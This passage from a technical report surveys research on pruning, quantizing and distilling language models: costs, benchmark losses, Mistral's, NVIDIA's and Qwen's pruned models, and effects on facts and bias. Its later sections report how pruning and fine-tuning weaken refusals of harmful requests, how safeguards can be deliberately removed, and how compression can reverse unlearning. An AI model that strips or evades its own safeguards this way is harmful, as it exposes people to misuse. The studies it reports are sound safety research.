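| 50 per cent | 19.0 billion | 89.6 | 72.8 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5 per cent | 15.0 billion | 86.0 | 73.3 | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25 per cent | 10.9 billion | 78.7 | 65.9 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

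The paper's title slightly overstates the results. With half the experts, the model solved one more HumanEval+ problem than before, which is noise, but lost 4.5 points on MBPP+, a statistically significant drop. Perplexity on general chat rose by 131 per cent. With a quarter of the experts, the model lost more than ten points on both coding tests.

However, perplexity is a poor measure of the damage. When Jha deleted half the experts at random, the model's perplexity on code fell to 4.82, better than the full model's, yet it solved only 31.1 per cent of HumanEval+. A model can predict other people's text well and still get stuck repeating itself when it has to continue from its own output. The 131 per cent rise therefore suggests that general ability suffered, but it doesn't measure how much.

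Jha recovered some of the loss by giving the version with a quarter of the experts some further training. The training data were 1,863 of the full model's answers to the calibration prompts. The training adjusted less than 1 per cent of the smaller model's parameters and left the experts unchanged. It took under three hours on one desktop machine and raised the score on HumanEval+ from 78.7 to 84.1 and on MBPP+ from 65.9 to 68.5.

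### About six cents of compute

Calibration needs only forward passes. Counting the three billion parameters that each token uses in Jha's model, these take:

2 × 3 billion × 3.15 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

At the speed and rental price used earlier, an H100 would finish in under a minute and a half and cost about six cents. Jha's software calculates the experts' outputs twice to measure them, which might nearly double both the time and the cost. Retraining the same pruned model on 50 billion tokens, the amount Xia and colleagues used for Sheared LLaMA, would take 6 × 3 billion × 50 billion, or 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 48,000 times as much.

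Very large models cost more to calibrate, but not much more. For models above 110 billion parameters, Lasby and colleagues used 12,228 samples of up to 16,384 tokens each, or at most 200 million tokens. Qwen3-Coder-480B uses 35 billion parameters per token, which puts the upper limit at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $43. Memory is the harder requirement, because at one byte per parameter the model takes up about 480 gigabytes, which usually means using a server with eight H100s. Jha's software also needs the whole model to fit in memory, so somebody whose machine is too small for the full model may not be able to prune it there. They could rent a larger machine for an afternoon or download a pruned version, and Lasby and colleagues have published several.

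Testing probably costs more than pruning, because a developer has to find out which of several pruned versions still works. These costs exclude training the parent model, as do the savings figures for dense models.

### Less memory at the same speed

The computation per token stays the same because each token still passes through eight experts. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) notes that deleting a quarter of the experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reduces memory by about a quarter but leaves the response time for a single request essentially unchanged. Jha also found no gain in generation speed.

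Deleting experts can still benefit a server that handles many requests at once. *TENP* (2026) reports that deleting half the experts of a Qwen model raised total throughput on one A100 chip by 41 per cent, probably because the chip had fewer different experts to read from memory. Removing neurons inside every expert, which does reduce the computation per token, raised throughput by 47 per cent.

This makes the method quite different from the dense pruning that Xia and colleagues or NVIDIA did, which produced small general-purpose models that run faster than their parents. Deleting experts from Qwen3.6 produces a model that needs as much computation as a three-billion-parameter one, the same as its parent, but 19 billion parameters still have to be stored.

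Deleting experts also leaves a model more specialised. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) pruned three smaller MoE models, using general text for calibration. They removed a quarter of the experts and replaced each with a constant, its average output. The models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 5 to 65 per cent of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at most 17 per cent on code. Calibrating on the subject being tested made a large difference. With mathematics calibration, one of the models, OLMoE, kept 97 per cent of its GSM8K score after losing half its experts.

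Rasymas and Kvedaras had broader needs because Hostinger's tasks include writing marketing emails and short descriptions in many languages. For products that generate text, they advise against deleting more than a quarter of the experts. Even with REAP, deleting half of them cut the Qwen model's score on email templates from 70.2 to 45.3. Most of that loss came from broken formatting and answers that never ended. The emails that met the format were nearly as good as before.

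### No scoring rule works for every model

Jha repeated the full experiment on the 26-billion-parameter MoE version of Google's Gemma 4, and the ranking of the methods reversed. REAP had worked best on Qwen, but using it to delete half of Gemma's experts lowered the HumanEval+ score by 16.5 points. With only a quarter of the experts left, the model solved none of the problems. A simpler rule, which keeps the experts that receive the most total router weight, lowered the score by 3.7 points when half the experts were deleted, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On Qwen, deleting three-quarters of the experts by this rule had left the model unable to complete the coding tests.

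Jha doesn't explain why, and the two designs differ in too many ways to guess the reason. In *DPMA*, Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026) found similar instability on multiple-choice tests. Among the existing methods they tested on four models, a merging method scored highest on two, REAP on one and deletion by frequency on the fourth.

How software handles the router weights after deleting experts can matter more than which experts it deletes. It can rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one, or leave them as they were. Ali and colleagues found that with half the experts gone, all four models they tried did better with the option used in their original training. Adding rescaling to the two models trained without it lowered their scores by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model and the size of the cut. Developers therefore can't assume that a published recipe will work on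 a new model, but at six cents a try they can afford to test several.

### Quantization is usually the better first step

Anyone short of memory can also quantize the model and keep all the experts. Jha compared the two approaches at similar file sizes:

| Version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts, 2-bit, first format | 13.0 GB | 89.6 | 73.0 |
| Half the experts, 5-bit | 13.3 GB | 91.5 | 74.9 |
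| All experts, 2-bit, second format | 13.5 GB | 84.8 | 75.4 |
| All experts, 3-bit | 17.1 GB | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| Half the experts, 8-bit | 19.75 GB | 89.6 | 72.8 |

The full model at three bits is smaller than the pruned model at eight bits and scores 4.8 points higher on MBPP+, so anyone with room for 17 gigabytes has no reason to prune. Jha advises quantizing down to three bits first and pruning only if the model still doesn't fit.

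Even below three bits, the evidence for pruning is weak. The pruned model clearly beat one of the 2-bit versions on HumanEval+, but its lead over the other was too small to distinguish from noise, and none of the three was clearly ahead on MBPP+. Jha also let the models see a failed test and try each problem once more. The 13-gigabyte full model then solved 86.0 per cent of the two sets combined, about the same as the full model at eight bits.

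Lasby and colleagues had found a much larger advantage from combining the two methods. They quantized Qwen3-30B to four bits, deleted half the experts and got 77.6 on a coding benchmark, compared with 28.6 for a 2-bit version that they list at the same size. Much of the difference between the two studies may be because Jha's 2-bit files were made with a more careful process that protects the most heavily used weights. In both studies, quantizing to four bits did little harm. Lasby and colleagues' 4-bit model with all its experts scored 80.5, while the 16-bit model with half its experts scored 78.0 and took up twice the space.

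Ali and colleagues compared two ways of compressing DeepSeek-V2-Lite to the same storage size. Deleting a quarter of the experts and storing the rest in four bits scored about four points higher on GSM8K than keeping all the experts in three bits, but the 3-bit version did better on general tasks.

### Deeper cuts in autumn 2026

REAP scores each expert separately, so it doesn't account for how experts depend on one another. Tseng and colleagues added a score for every pair, so that their method avoids deleting both experts in a pair that often works on the same token. With 40 to 50 per cent of the experts deleted, their method beat REAP in every test of fixing real software, by 2.8 points on average.

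In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) search for the set of experts that together best reproduce a layer's original output. They then adjust the weights of those experts, one layer at a time, to reduce the remaining difference. This light form of retraining used four to eight H100s.

The largest model tested was Qwen3-235B. The full model scored 97.6 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With three-quarters of its experts removed, it scored 84.1 using REAP, 91.9 using the new selection method, and 94.7 when the weight adjustment was added. Coding scores fell further, even with fewer experts removed. With 62.5 per cent of the experts gone, the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 66.7 to 56.2, compared with 41.2 using REAP alone.

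Markovic-Voronov and colleagues show that better selection of experts can recover a good deal of the lost performance, at least on models and tests other than Jha's. This qualifies Jha's conclusion that deep cuts remove capacity everywhere and that better selection can't repair them. Jha had tried several other ways of choosing which quarter of the experts to keep, and the best raised the HumanEval+ score only from 78.7 to 82.9. Jha also inferred this from the fact that the problems the pruned model failed had relied on the deleted experts hardly more than the problems it solved.

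But they made a separate pruned model for each subject, calibrated on problems that the full model had solved correctly. Irureta and colleagues tried to keep the model's general ability. Their method learns how many experts each layer should keep, and whether to delete each expert, merge it into another or redirect its tokens to another. At the deepest cuts, it did better than every earlier method they tested.

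Both teams removed three-quarters of the experts from Qwen3-30B, so their results are roughly comparable. The mathematics specialist scored 87.4 on MATH-500, compared with 96.4 for the full model. The general model fell from 72.0 to 51.5 on eight multiple-choice tests where guessing scores 34.4, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

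## Tests of derived models: which abilities and safeguards survive

Researchers who develop a pruning method usually choose its tests, and many rely on multiple-choice questions. In 2026 several outside groups tested pruned models on a wider range of tasks and found much larger losses, especially in mathematics and code. Some also checked whether the models still refuse harmful requests.

### Retraining on a single GPU

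Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, studied how much a pruned model can recover if its developer has one 80-gigabyte GPU and no large body of training text. They removed about a quarter of the layers from chat models with two to eight billion parameters from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. They then trained each pruned model on the original model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts.

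This worked better than training on the ready-made answers in the same datasets. With one set of prompts, it raised the pruned Llama-3.1-8B from 66 to 91 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests. On tasks that required writing, the same model kept only 62 per cent of its original score on average. It kept 86 per cent on summarising news articles, 72 per cent on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and less than half on two sets of programming problems.

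Shrestha and colleagues then made the task easier by retraining every parameter of the pruned models on the original models' solutions to GSM8K's training problems and testing them on new problems of the same kind. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5, compared with 79.3 before pruning. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 2.1 to 65.2, compared with 89.4. These are the highest scores at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the pruned models' performance. The pruned Mistral model reached only 11.3, compared with 46.1 before pruning, though the solutions it learned from contained more mistakes.

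When Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned Qwen model on a million general answers, about ten times as many as before, its GSM8K score rose from 33 to 54 per cent of its original level. But the model got worse at summarising and at one of the coding tests, so its average across the four writing tasks hardly changed. A million answers is still far less text than the 94 billion tokens NVIDIA used for Minitron, and the model might recover more fully with that much training.

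Lighter cuts did much less harm. Removing two layers left Llama and Qwen with 85 to 90 per cent of their performance, but made them only 10 to 15 per cent faster.

### Simple sums and missing brackets

To find out what the models had lost, Shrestha and colleagues gave them sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked whether the correct digit got the highest probability. Across three models, average accuracy fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent after pruning and recovered to 51.1 per cent after retraining. Because the answer is a single token, the drop cannot be explained by errors building up over a long written calculation. They also gave Qwen 200 Python expressions that each lacked a final closing bracket. Pruning roughly halved its accuracy, and retraining regained less than ten percentage points.

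Most of the additional failures on GSM8K after pruning came from faulty reasoning, and fewer came from poor arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues had another AI model classify 100 wrong answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained version. Answers with only calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while those with only reasoning errors stayed about the same, at 67 and 66. But the pruned model got about 70 per cent of all the problems wrong, compared with 11 per cent for the original. It therefore failed about 47 per cent of the problems through reasoning errors alone, up from 7 per cent, and about 16 per cent through calculation errors alone, up from 1.5 per cent.

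### A public model after 94 billion tokens

Shrestha and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, the public version of the shallower model that Sreenivas and colleagues had made from Llama 3.1 8B. After some extra training to answer questions, it scored 23.9 on GSM8K (49 per cent of its parent's score) and 15.3 on the programming problems of MBPP+ (34 per cent). On the one-digit sums, accuracy fell from 58 per cent to 13 per cent after pruning, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the skill did not return after all the retraining.

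Shrestha and colleagues called this "not a clean causal comparison" because Minitron differed from their own models in how many layers NVIDIA removed, how it chose them, and what text and training followed. NVIDIA also reported better results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions, which the public version had not received. In the company's own tests, the narrowed version scored more than twice as high on GSM8K. The result is therefore better evidence against removing many layers than against pruning in general.

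### Why common tests miss the damage

A multiple-choice test only requires a model to rank the listed answers. To solve a mathematics problem, a model may have to write several hundred tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. If the chance of an unrecoverable error is 0.1 per cent per token, the model will complete a 300-token solution correctly about 74 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to 1 per cent, it will succeed only 5 per cent of the time. The same rise would barely change its score on a test with one-token answers.

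Perplexity hides losses because it averages over all the tokens in a text, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred is a number that the model has to work out. If the probability it gives to the correct number falls from 90 to 10 per cent, perplexity rises by only about 2 per cent, even though the model now gets most of these numbers wrong.

Percentages of the parent's score can also mislead, because guessing earns points. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B kept 76 per cent of its score on the exam questions of MMLU, which sounds tolerable. But it had scored only 32 to begin with, and guessing scores 25. They corrected for this as follows:

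corrected share = (pruned score − guessing score) / (original score − guessing score)

The result was −0.05, so the pruned model was doing no better than chance.

All four models lost at least 93 per cent of their GSM8K score and at least 95 per cent of their score on function calling, which means writing a correctly formed request to another program. After retraining on a million tokens of text, much of it similar to the tests, they regained 54 to 97 per cent of their original function-calling scores, but only 15 to 38 per cent of their original GSM8K scores. With 4.5 million tokens, the GSM8K range rose to 29 to 58 per cent. Dhoka and colleagues did most of the work on two of the models with laptop GPUs, so almost anyone could do this kind of repair, though the repaired models are still poor at mathematics.

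### Pruning, quantization and distillation compared

von Rad and colleagues, whose cost estimate for Minitron came up earlier, also compared what different methods do to the same model. The table gives their scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The multilingual test contains exam questions in the style of MMLU, and IFBench measures how well a model follows detailed instructions.

| Version | MMLU | Multilingual | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFBench |
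|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 61.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 28.3 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 61.4 | 49.3 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| Half the weights, SparseGPT | 48.3 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 8.4 | 25.0 |
| Half the weights, Wanda | 40.6 | 40.7 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 20.7 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.9 | 42.8 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 58.0 | 42.5 | 51.6 | 12.4 | 12.7 |

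Quantization did the least harm, although the 4-bit models still lost about a third of their score on MATH-500, the hardest mathematics test in the table. The Minitron models kept nearly all of their parent's English MMLU score but lost about a quarter of the multilingual score. Models that were sparsely pruned without retraining did badly at almost everything except following instructions.

The comparison is unfair to Minitron, however. The original in the table appears to be Meta's chat model, while the public Minitron models have had no training to follow instructions. That probably explains much of their low IFBench score. The mismatch also affects GSM8K, where Shrestha and colleagues' percentages imply that Minitron's parent scored about 49. The narrower model scored no lower than that, though this second comparison is rough because the two groups ran the test differently.

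How much ability survives also depends on the parent model. Qwen2.5-7B kept 87 per cent of its GSM8K score after Wanda removed half its weights, compared with 25 per cent for Llama. Larger models also lose less when pruned. In the Qwen3 family, Wanda cut the 0.6B model's GSM8K score from 41.3 to 4.8, but the 14B model's only from 89.3 to 79.0. A developer who needs a very small model may therefore do better to prune a large model than one that is already small, though these results come from sparse rather than structured pruning.

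Calibration data made a large difference, as it did for models pruned by removing experts. SparseGPT normally calibrates on general web text to decide which weights to remove. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55.0, and its MMLU score also rose. Part of the damage measured in outside tests may therefore come from default settings.

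### Lost facts and new biases

Compression can change many of a model's answers even when its average accuracy stays stable. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion parameters and asked them questions about people, places and works. Even mild compression, such as 4-bit quantization or removing 5 per cent of the layers, made 22 to 35 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy changed much less because some wrong answers became right.

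The models often remained fairly confident in their new mistakes, with a typical estimated probability of 40 to 60 per cent. Surprisingly, they lost a larger share of their correct answers on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. After the 5 per cent layer cut, the losses were about 40 per cent and 19 per cent respectively. The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions.

Von Rad and colleagues found that Llama kept about 90 per cent of its truthfulness score whether it was quantized or had half its weights removed, while the two Minitron models kept 71 and 54 per cent. The score covers false claims, invented facts and a tendency to agree with the user. Unlike some of their other measures of reliability, it fell broadly in line with ability.

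Bias can also shift in ways that an average hides. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), an early study of the subject, found that the effects of compression differed greatly between measures such as fairness and toxicity. In Wu and colleagues' tests, removing 15 per cent of one model's layers hardly changed its average bias score, but made it about seven points more likely to choose stereotypical answers about men and nine points less likely to do so about women.

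In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested models on questions about people that gave too little information to answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". After Wanda removed half the weights of Mistral-7B, the model's perplexity rose by only 3.5 per cent, but its share of stereotypical answers rose from 28 to 52 per cent. They call this a "Smart Pruning Paradox" because a method that preserves a model's language ability well can still make bias worse. But the other two models they tested, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, gave almost exactly as many stereotypical answers as before at the same level of pruning.

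They also found that models with 70 per cent of their weights removed gave stereotypical answers to 48 to 59 per cent of the questions on which they had given none before pruning. Much of this was probably guessing, since each question has three options and the heavily pruned models chose the stereotypical one 33 to 41 per cent of the time. In a companion paper, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), they found new stereotypical answers to 6 to 21 per cent of such questions after quantization to three bits. They consider pruning far riskier than quantization, but removing 70 per cent of the weights is also a much harsher treatment.

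There is less evidence on toxicity. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) compares ordinary SparseGPT with a version that also tries to limit bias, and reports that the second version produced fewer toxic or otherwise unsafe responses in three model families. Because both versions are pruned, the comparison shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't show how much toxicity pruning adds.

### Refusing harmful requests

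Late in a model's training, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that this training can be shallow, mostly affecting the first few tokens of an answer, and cites a recent study in which distillation and further training made models less safe.

All four of Dhoka and colleagues' models refused fewer harmful requests after losing layers. They refused between 66 and 97 per cent before pruning and between 29 and 51 per cent afterwards. Some of the drop probably came from broken output, since a model that can't write coherently can't write a refusal. The researchers counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and did not check whether the remaining answers would help someone with bad intentions.

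How often the pruned model refused requests after retraining depended on the retraining data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 per cent of harmful requests and 51 per cent of harmless ones. When the retraining data included examples of the original's refusals, the pruned model returned to about the same level of refusal. Without those examples, it refused 50 per cent of harmful requests and 6 per cent of harmless ones. By then it had regained much of its ability to answer properly, so this lower refusal rate is better evidence of a weakened safeguard than the drop straight after pruning.

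Pruning reduced refusals less in larger models. The table shows the percentage of requests for help with misuse that von Rad and colleagues' models refused. The 2:4 versions keep two of every four weights.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 87.1 | 89.4 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| Half the weights, SparseGPT | 80.1 | 81.9 |
| Half the weights, Wanda | 77.9 | 85.9 |
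| Half the weights, SparseGPT 2:4 | 68.3 | 79.4 |
| Half the weights, Wanda 2:4 | 59.5 | 83.8 |

Quantization barely changed the refusals, while pruning reduced them in every case. *SafeStart* (2026), a paper on the safety of MoE models that use fewer experts per token, cites similar findings from other researchers. In those findings, quantizing weights had little effect on the safety of most dense models, while compressing MoE models made them less safe.

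The two Minitron models refused only 36 per cent of the misuse requests. The public versions came out before any safety training, so it would be wrong to blame pruning for the low rate. The results show what to expect when somebody prunes a base model, which has few safeguards to lose, and skips the safety training that a careful developer would add.

von Rad and colleagues conclude that a compressed model's performance does not predict its safety, having found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the two. That figure is doubtful. Their safety score is an average of three tests, one of which measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing. The software that judged the jailbreak answers agreed with a human on only eight of 13 examples. Several different models also have exactly the same jailbreak score to two decimal places, which suggests a mistake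 in the results.

On the misuse requests, the software agreed with the human in all 13 examples. For these requests alone, the rank correlation between refusals and retained knowledge is about 0.67. Models that were more damaged by pruning also tended to refuse less, but there are many exceptions, so developers still need to test refusals directly.

Pruning doesn't have to weaken safeguards. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes parts of the model associated with unsafe answers, and reports that refusals on one test rose from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) presents a method meant to protect the parts that matter for refusal. At a pruning ratio of 30 per cent, a Llama-2 chat model pruned this way failed to refuse 22 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a similar method without this protection. Both results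 come from the methods' inventors and need independent confirmation.

Retraining can itself change a model's safeguards, even when the data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made unpruned chat models much more willing to comply with harmful requests. A few dozen examples of safe behaviour, and in some cases only ten, reversed the damage. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more often. In one case in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated material left a model refusing every harmful request in the test, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 2.8 to 15.6 per cent.

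None of these experiments tested whether a chat model's refusals survive retraining on tens of billions of tokens of web text, which is how both NVIDIA and Xia and colleagues retrained their pruned models. Such text contains few refusals, so the model's refusals would probably weaken unless the developer added safety training at the end. The studies of short retraining runs suggest that this would take little compute.

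### Removing safeguards on purpose

Someone can deliberately remove a model's refusals without making the model smaller. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explain in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) that refusal can depend on a small part of a network, which makes it easy to disable. They propose training a model so that refusal depends on more of its components, and report that this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples is another well-known way to undo safety training.

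Ordinary pruning therefore does little to help a malicious user evade safeguards, because that user can alter the parent model directly. Accidental loss of safeguards matters more for a well-meaning developer who prunes a chat model to save money, sees that its benchmark scores have held up, and releases it without checking what it still refuses.

### Knowledge the parent never learned

A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats lacked this knowledge and were hard to teach it afterwards. Filtering worked less well against toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The paper suggests that specific scientific facts come from a few documents and can be removed with them, while general attitudes aren't confined to so few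 sources.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that fine-tuning can quickly undo unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress what it knows, and that filtering a subject out of the training data holds up better. They combined filtering with repeated suppression of the subject during the original training. In their test, which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, a one-billion-parameter model trained with both methods needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

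Compression can interfere with unlearning. *TRACE* (2026) reports that heavy pruning partly reversed it in one model. *KUDA* (2026) cites evidence that quantization can do the same, although its own unlearning method resisted this. Distillation may help. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a student that started from random weights and learned from an unlearned model was much slower to relearn the suppressed knowledge. A pruned student starts from its parent's weights instead, so it may inherit traces of that knowledge.

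Pruning can't add a fact that filtering kept out of the parent model, but retraining the pruned model might. A developer who trains it on 50 or 100 billion tokens of ordinary web pages may teach it some of what the original developer left out. It is unclear how much the model would learn, because these experiments tested fine-tuning rather than that kind of retraining. To be reasonably sure that the knowledge stays absent, the developer retraining the model would have to filter the new text too.

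## Developers' reports: who has built models this way

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far to study pruning itself. Companies also prune models to make products, and their technical reports describe what that takes. Most of these companies started from a large model they had trained themselves.

### Mistral's cascade from 24 to 3 billion parameters

The French company Mistral released its Ministral 3 models in December 2025. It made them from Mistral Small 3.1, its own dense model with 24 billion parameters, in a repeating loop that *Ministral 3* calls Cascade Distillation:

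1. Prune the parent to 14 billion parameters.
2. Train the pruned model to match the parent's next-token probabilities, on passages of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Train a copy of the result on passages of up to 262,144 tokens, and release that copy as the 14B model.
4. Prune the model from step 2 to 8 billion parameters and repeat, then do the same for 3 billion.

The 24B parent is the teacher for every smaller model. Mistral runs its training text through the cascade only once, so the 8B model's training continues from where the 14B model's short-passage training stopped.

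Mistral keeps the layers with the highest ratio between the length of the vector that leaves the layer and the length of the vector that enters it. Like block importance, this measure needs only one run of the model, but block importance depends on the vector's direction instead of its length. Mistral's method could therefore remove a layer that turns the vector without lengthening it, even though block importance would rate that layer as important.

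Mistral keeps the feed-forward channels with the largest average intermediate values, much as NVIDIA does. Its way of reducing the hidden size, which is the length of the list of numbers that passes through the network, is more unusual. NVIDIA deletes positions from this list, but useful information may be spread over many positions. Mistral uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of positions that vary most. If two positions always rise and fall together, for example, one number can stand in for both. Mistral rotates the whole list so that these combinations come first, then cuts off the end, going from 5,120 numbers in the 14B model to 4,096 in the 8B one. Every layer must use the same rotation because they all read from and add to the same list.

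Mistral trained the models on one to three trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. It doesn't report the compute, but if each of the three sizes used one trillion tokens, the total including the teacher's share would be 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $900,000 at the rental price used earlier. At three trillion tokens each, it would cost $2.7 million. That is still a large project, but it uses 6 to 18 times less compute than training the same three sizes from scratch on 36 trillion tokens.

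Mistral tested its base models against Qwen 3 and the parent:

| Base model | MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | TriviaQA (facts) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (parent) | 82.7 | 79.3 | 55.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.7 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 79.3 | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.4 | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 73.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
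| Qwen 3 4B | 75.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

These are good results for so little training text, but not all of them held up after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. On MATH, Mistral's 8B base model had scored higher than Alibaba's closest equivalent, but its assistant version scored 87.6 to Alibaba's 94.6. The versions trained to reason at length did better against their rivals. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Mistral's 14B model scored 85.0 and Alibaba's Qwen model 73.7, and Mistral's smaller models scored close to their rivals.

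### Better than the parent at mathematics

All three derived models beat their parent on MATH, even the one with an eighth of its parameters. The 14B and 8B models also beat it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 39.9 to 36.9.

Removing parameters is very unlikely to have made the models better at mathematics. They also trained on much more text, and the choice of teacher probably mattered too. In a test with the 3B model, Mistral compared two teachers, the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 and the version trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version gave clearly better results in mathematics and code, and about the same results on knowledge. The parent in the table is the base version, so if the released models learned from the instruction-trained version, as would make sense given these results, their teacher was probably better at mathematics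 than the parent they are compared with.

The experiment lacks a control in which the full 24B model is trained further on the same text with the same teacher. That model would probably have improved too.

Mistral's 14B base model turned out worse when the teacher was Mistral Medium 3 than when it was the smaller, less capable Mistral Small 3.1, even when Mistral ignored the extra compute needed to run the larger teacher. This fits the finding by Busbridge and colleagues that a student model can be too weak to imitate a much stronger teacher. However, the stronger teacher helped during the later instruction training.

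Factual knowledge declined steadily as the models got smaller. TriviaQA scores fell from 79.3 for the parent to 59.2 for the 3B model, and scores on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, fell from 51.3 to 23.3. Outside tests of pruned models had found nearly the opposite, that written mathematics collapsed while multiple-choice scores held up, but those models had received far less retraining. With a trillion tokens or more and a suitable teacher, a small model can evidently relearn to solve written problems, but it probably lacks room to store as many facts.

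### Large companies filling out their ranges

Meta had done something similar in 2024, when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make the Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters. It then trained them on up to nine trillion tokens, with the 8B and 70B models as teachers. That is more text than NVIDIA used to train Minitron's 15B parent. Pruning gave Meta a better starting point, but these were still very large training runs.

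NVIDIA routinely prunes its own models. *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) describes a model cut from a 9B one, which NVIDIA had pruned from a 12B model. The method comes from *Nemotron Elastic* (2025). A small added network, trained together with the model, determines how many layers, channels and other parts to remove to reach the target size, which avoids training and comparing several candidate shapes. NVIDIA then distilled the 4B model on 63 billion tokens of short passages and 150 billion of longer ones. Including the teacher's computation, the distillation took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or $28,000.

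NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* model card describes the model as "trained from scratch by NVIDIA" and, a few lines later, as "compressed from" the 9B model. Anyone counting pruned models by searching such descriptions could easily misclassify it.

A later version of the method produces several model sizes at once. According to *Star Elastic* (2026), NVIDIA made 23B and 12B versions of its 30B Nemotron model in a single training run of 160 billion tokens. The smaller models use subsets of the largest one's weights, so all three together take up 58.9 gigabytes instead of 126.1.

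Some of NVIDIA's pruned models are still large. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, reduced the company's Nemotron 3 Super, an MoE model, from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters. They kept all of its experts but narrowed them by different amounts in different layers. They also reduced the number of experts each token uses from 22 per layer to between 4 and 18. They cut the model in three rounds and retrained it after each, using 120 billion tokens in total. They then trained it on up to 100 billion tokens at each of two longer passage lengths. The cuts had hurt software engineering most, so they added reinforcement learning on that. Their aim was to serve about twice as much text from the same eight chips, which has little to do with making models cheaper to build.

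*SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the most informative experiment of this group. The team cut Qwen3-Next, an 80B MoE model that uses three billion parameters per token, to a 23B model that uses two billion. They removed the last 12 of its 48 layers, reduced the hidden size by a quarter and halved the number of experts.

They also trained a network of the same shape from random weights, with the same teacher and the same 120 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues had left distillation out of their controlled comparison. The pruned model averaged 73.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the model trained from random weights, 70.0 for pruning without distillation, and 82.7 for the parent. Inherited weights therefore mattered more than the teacher in this test, but 120 billion tokens is a short run, and the advantage would probably shrink in a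 longer one.

Tang and colleagues tried REAP, simpler rules and several kinds of merging on a smaller model. After 400 billion tokens of retraining, it hardly mattered how they chose which experts to delete or merge, and no method was consistently best. The choice of method can decide whether a model works at all without retraining, but it seems to matter much less after long retraining.

SlimQwen's developers report that cutting in two stages consistently beats a single cut, but their own scores are more mixed. The version they chose as the final SlimQwen beat the single cut on five benchmarks and lost on three, including a drop from 74.0 to 70.7 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the 400-billion-token run took only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, including the teacher's computation, because each token uses so few parameters. A company starting from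 somebody else's MoE model could afford that if it had the text and the engineers.

### A Polish model with help from NVIDIA

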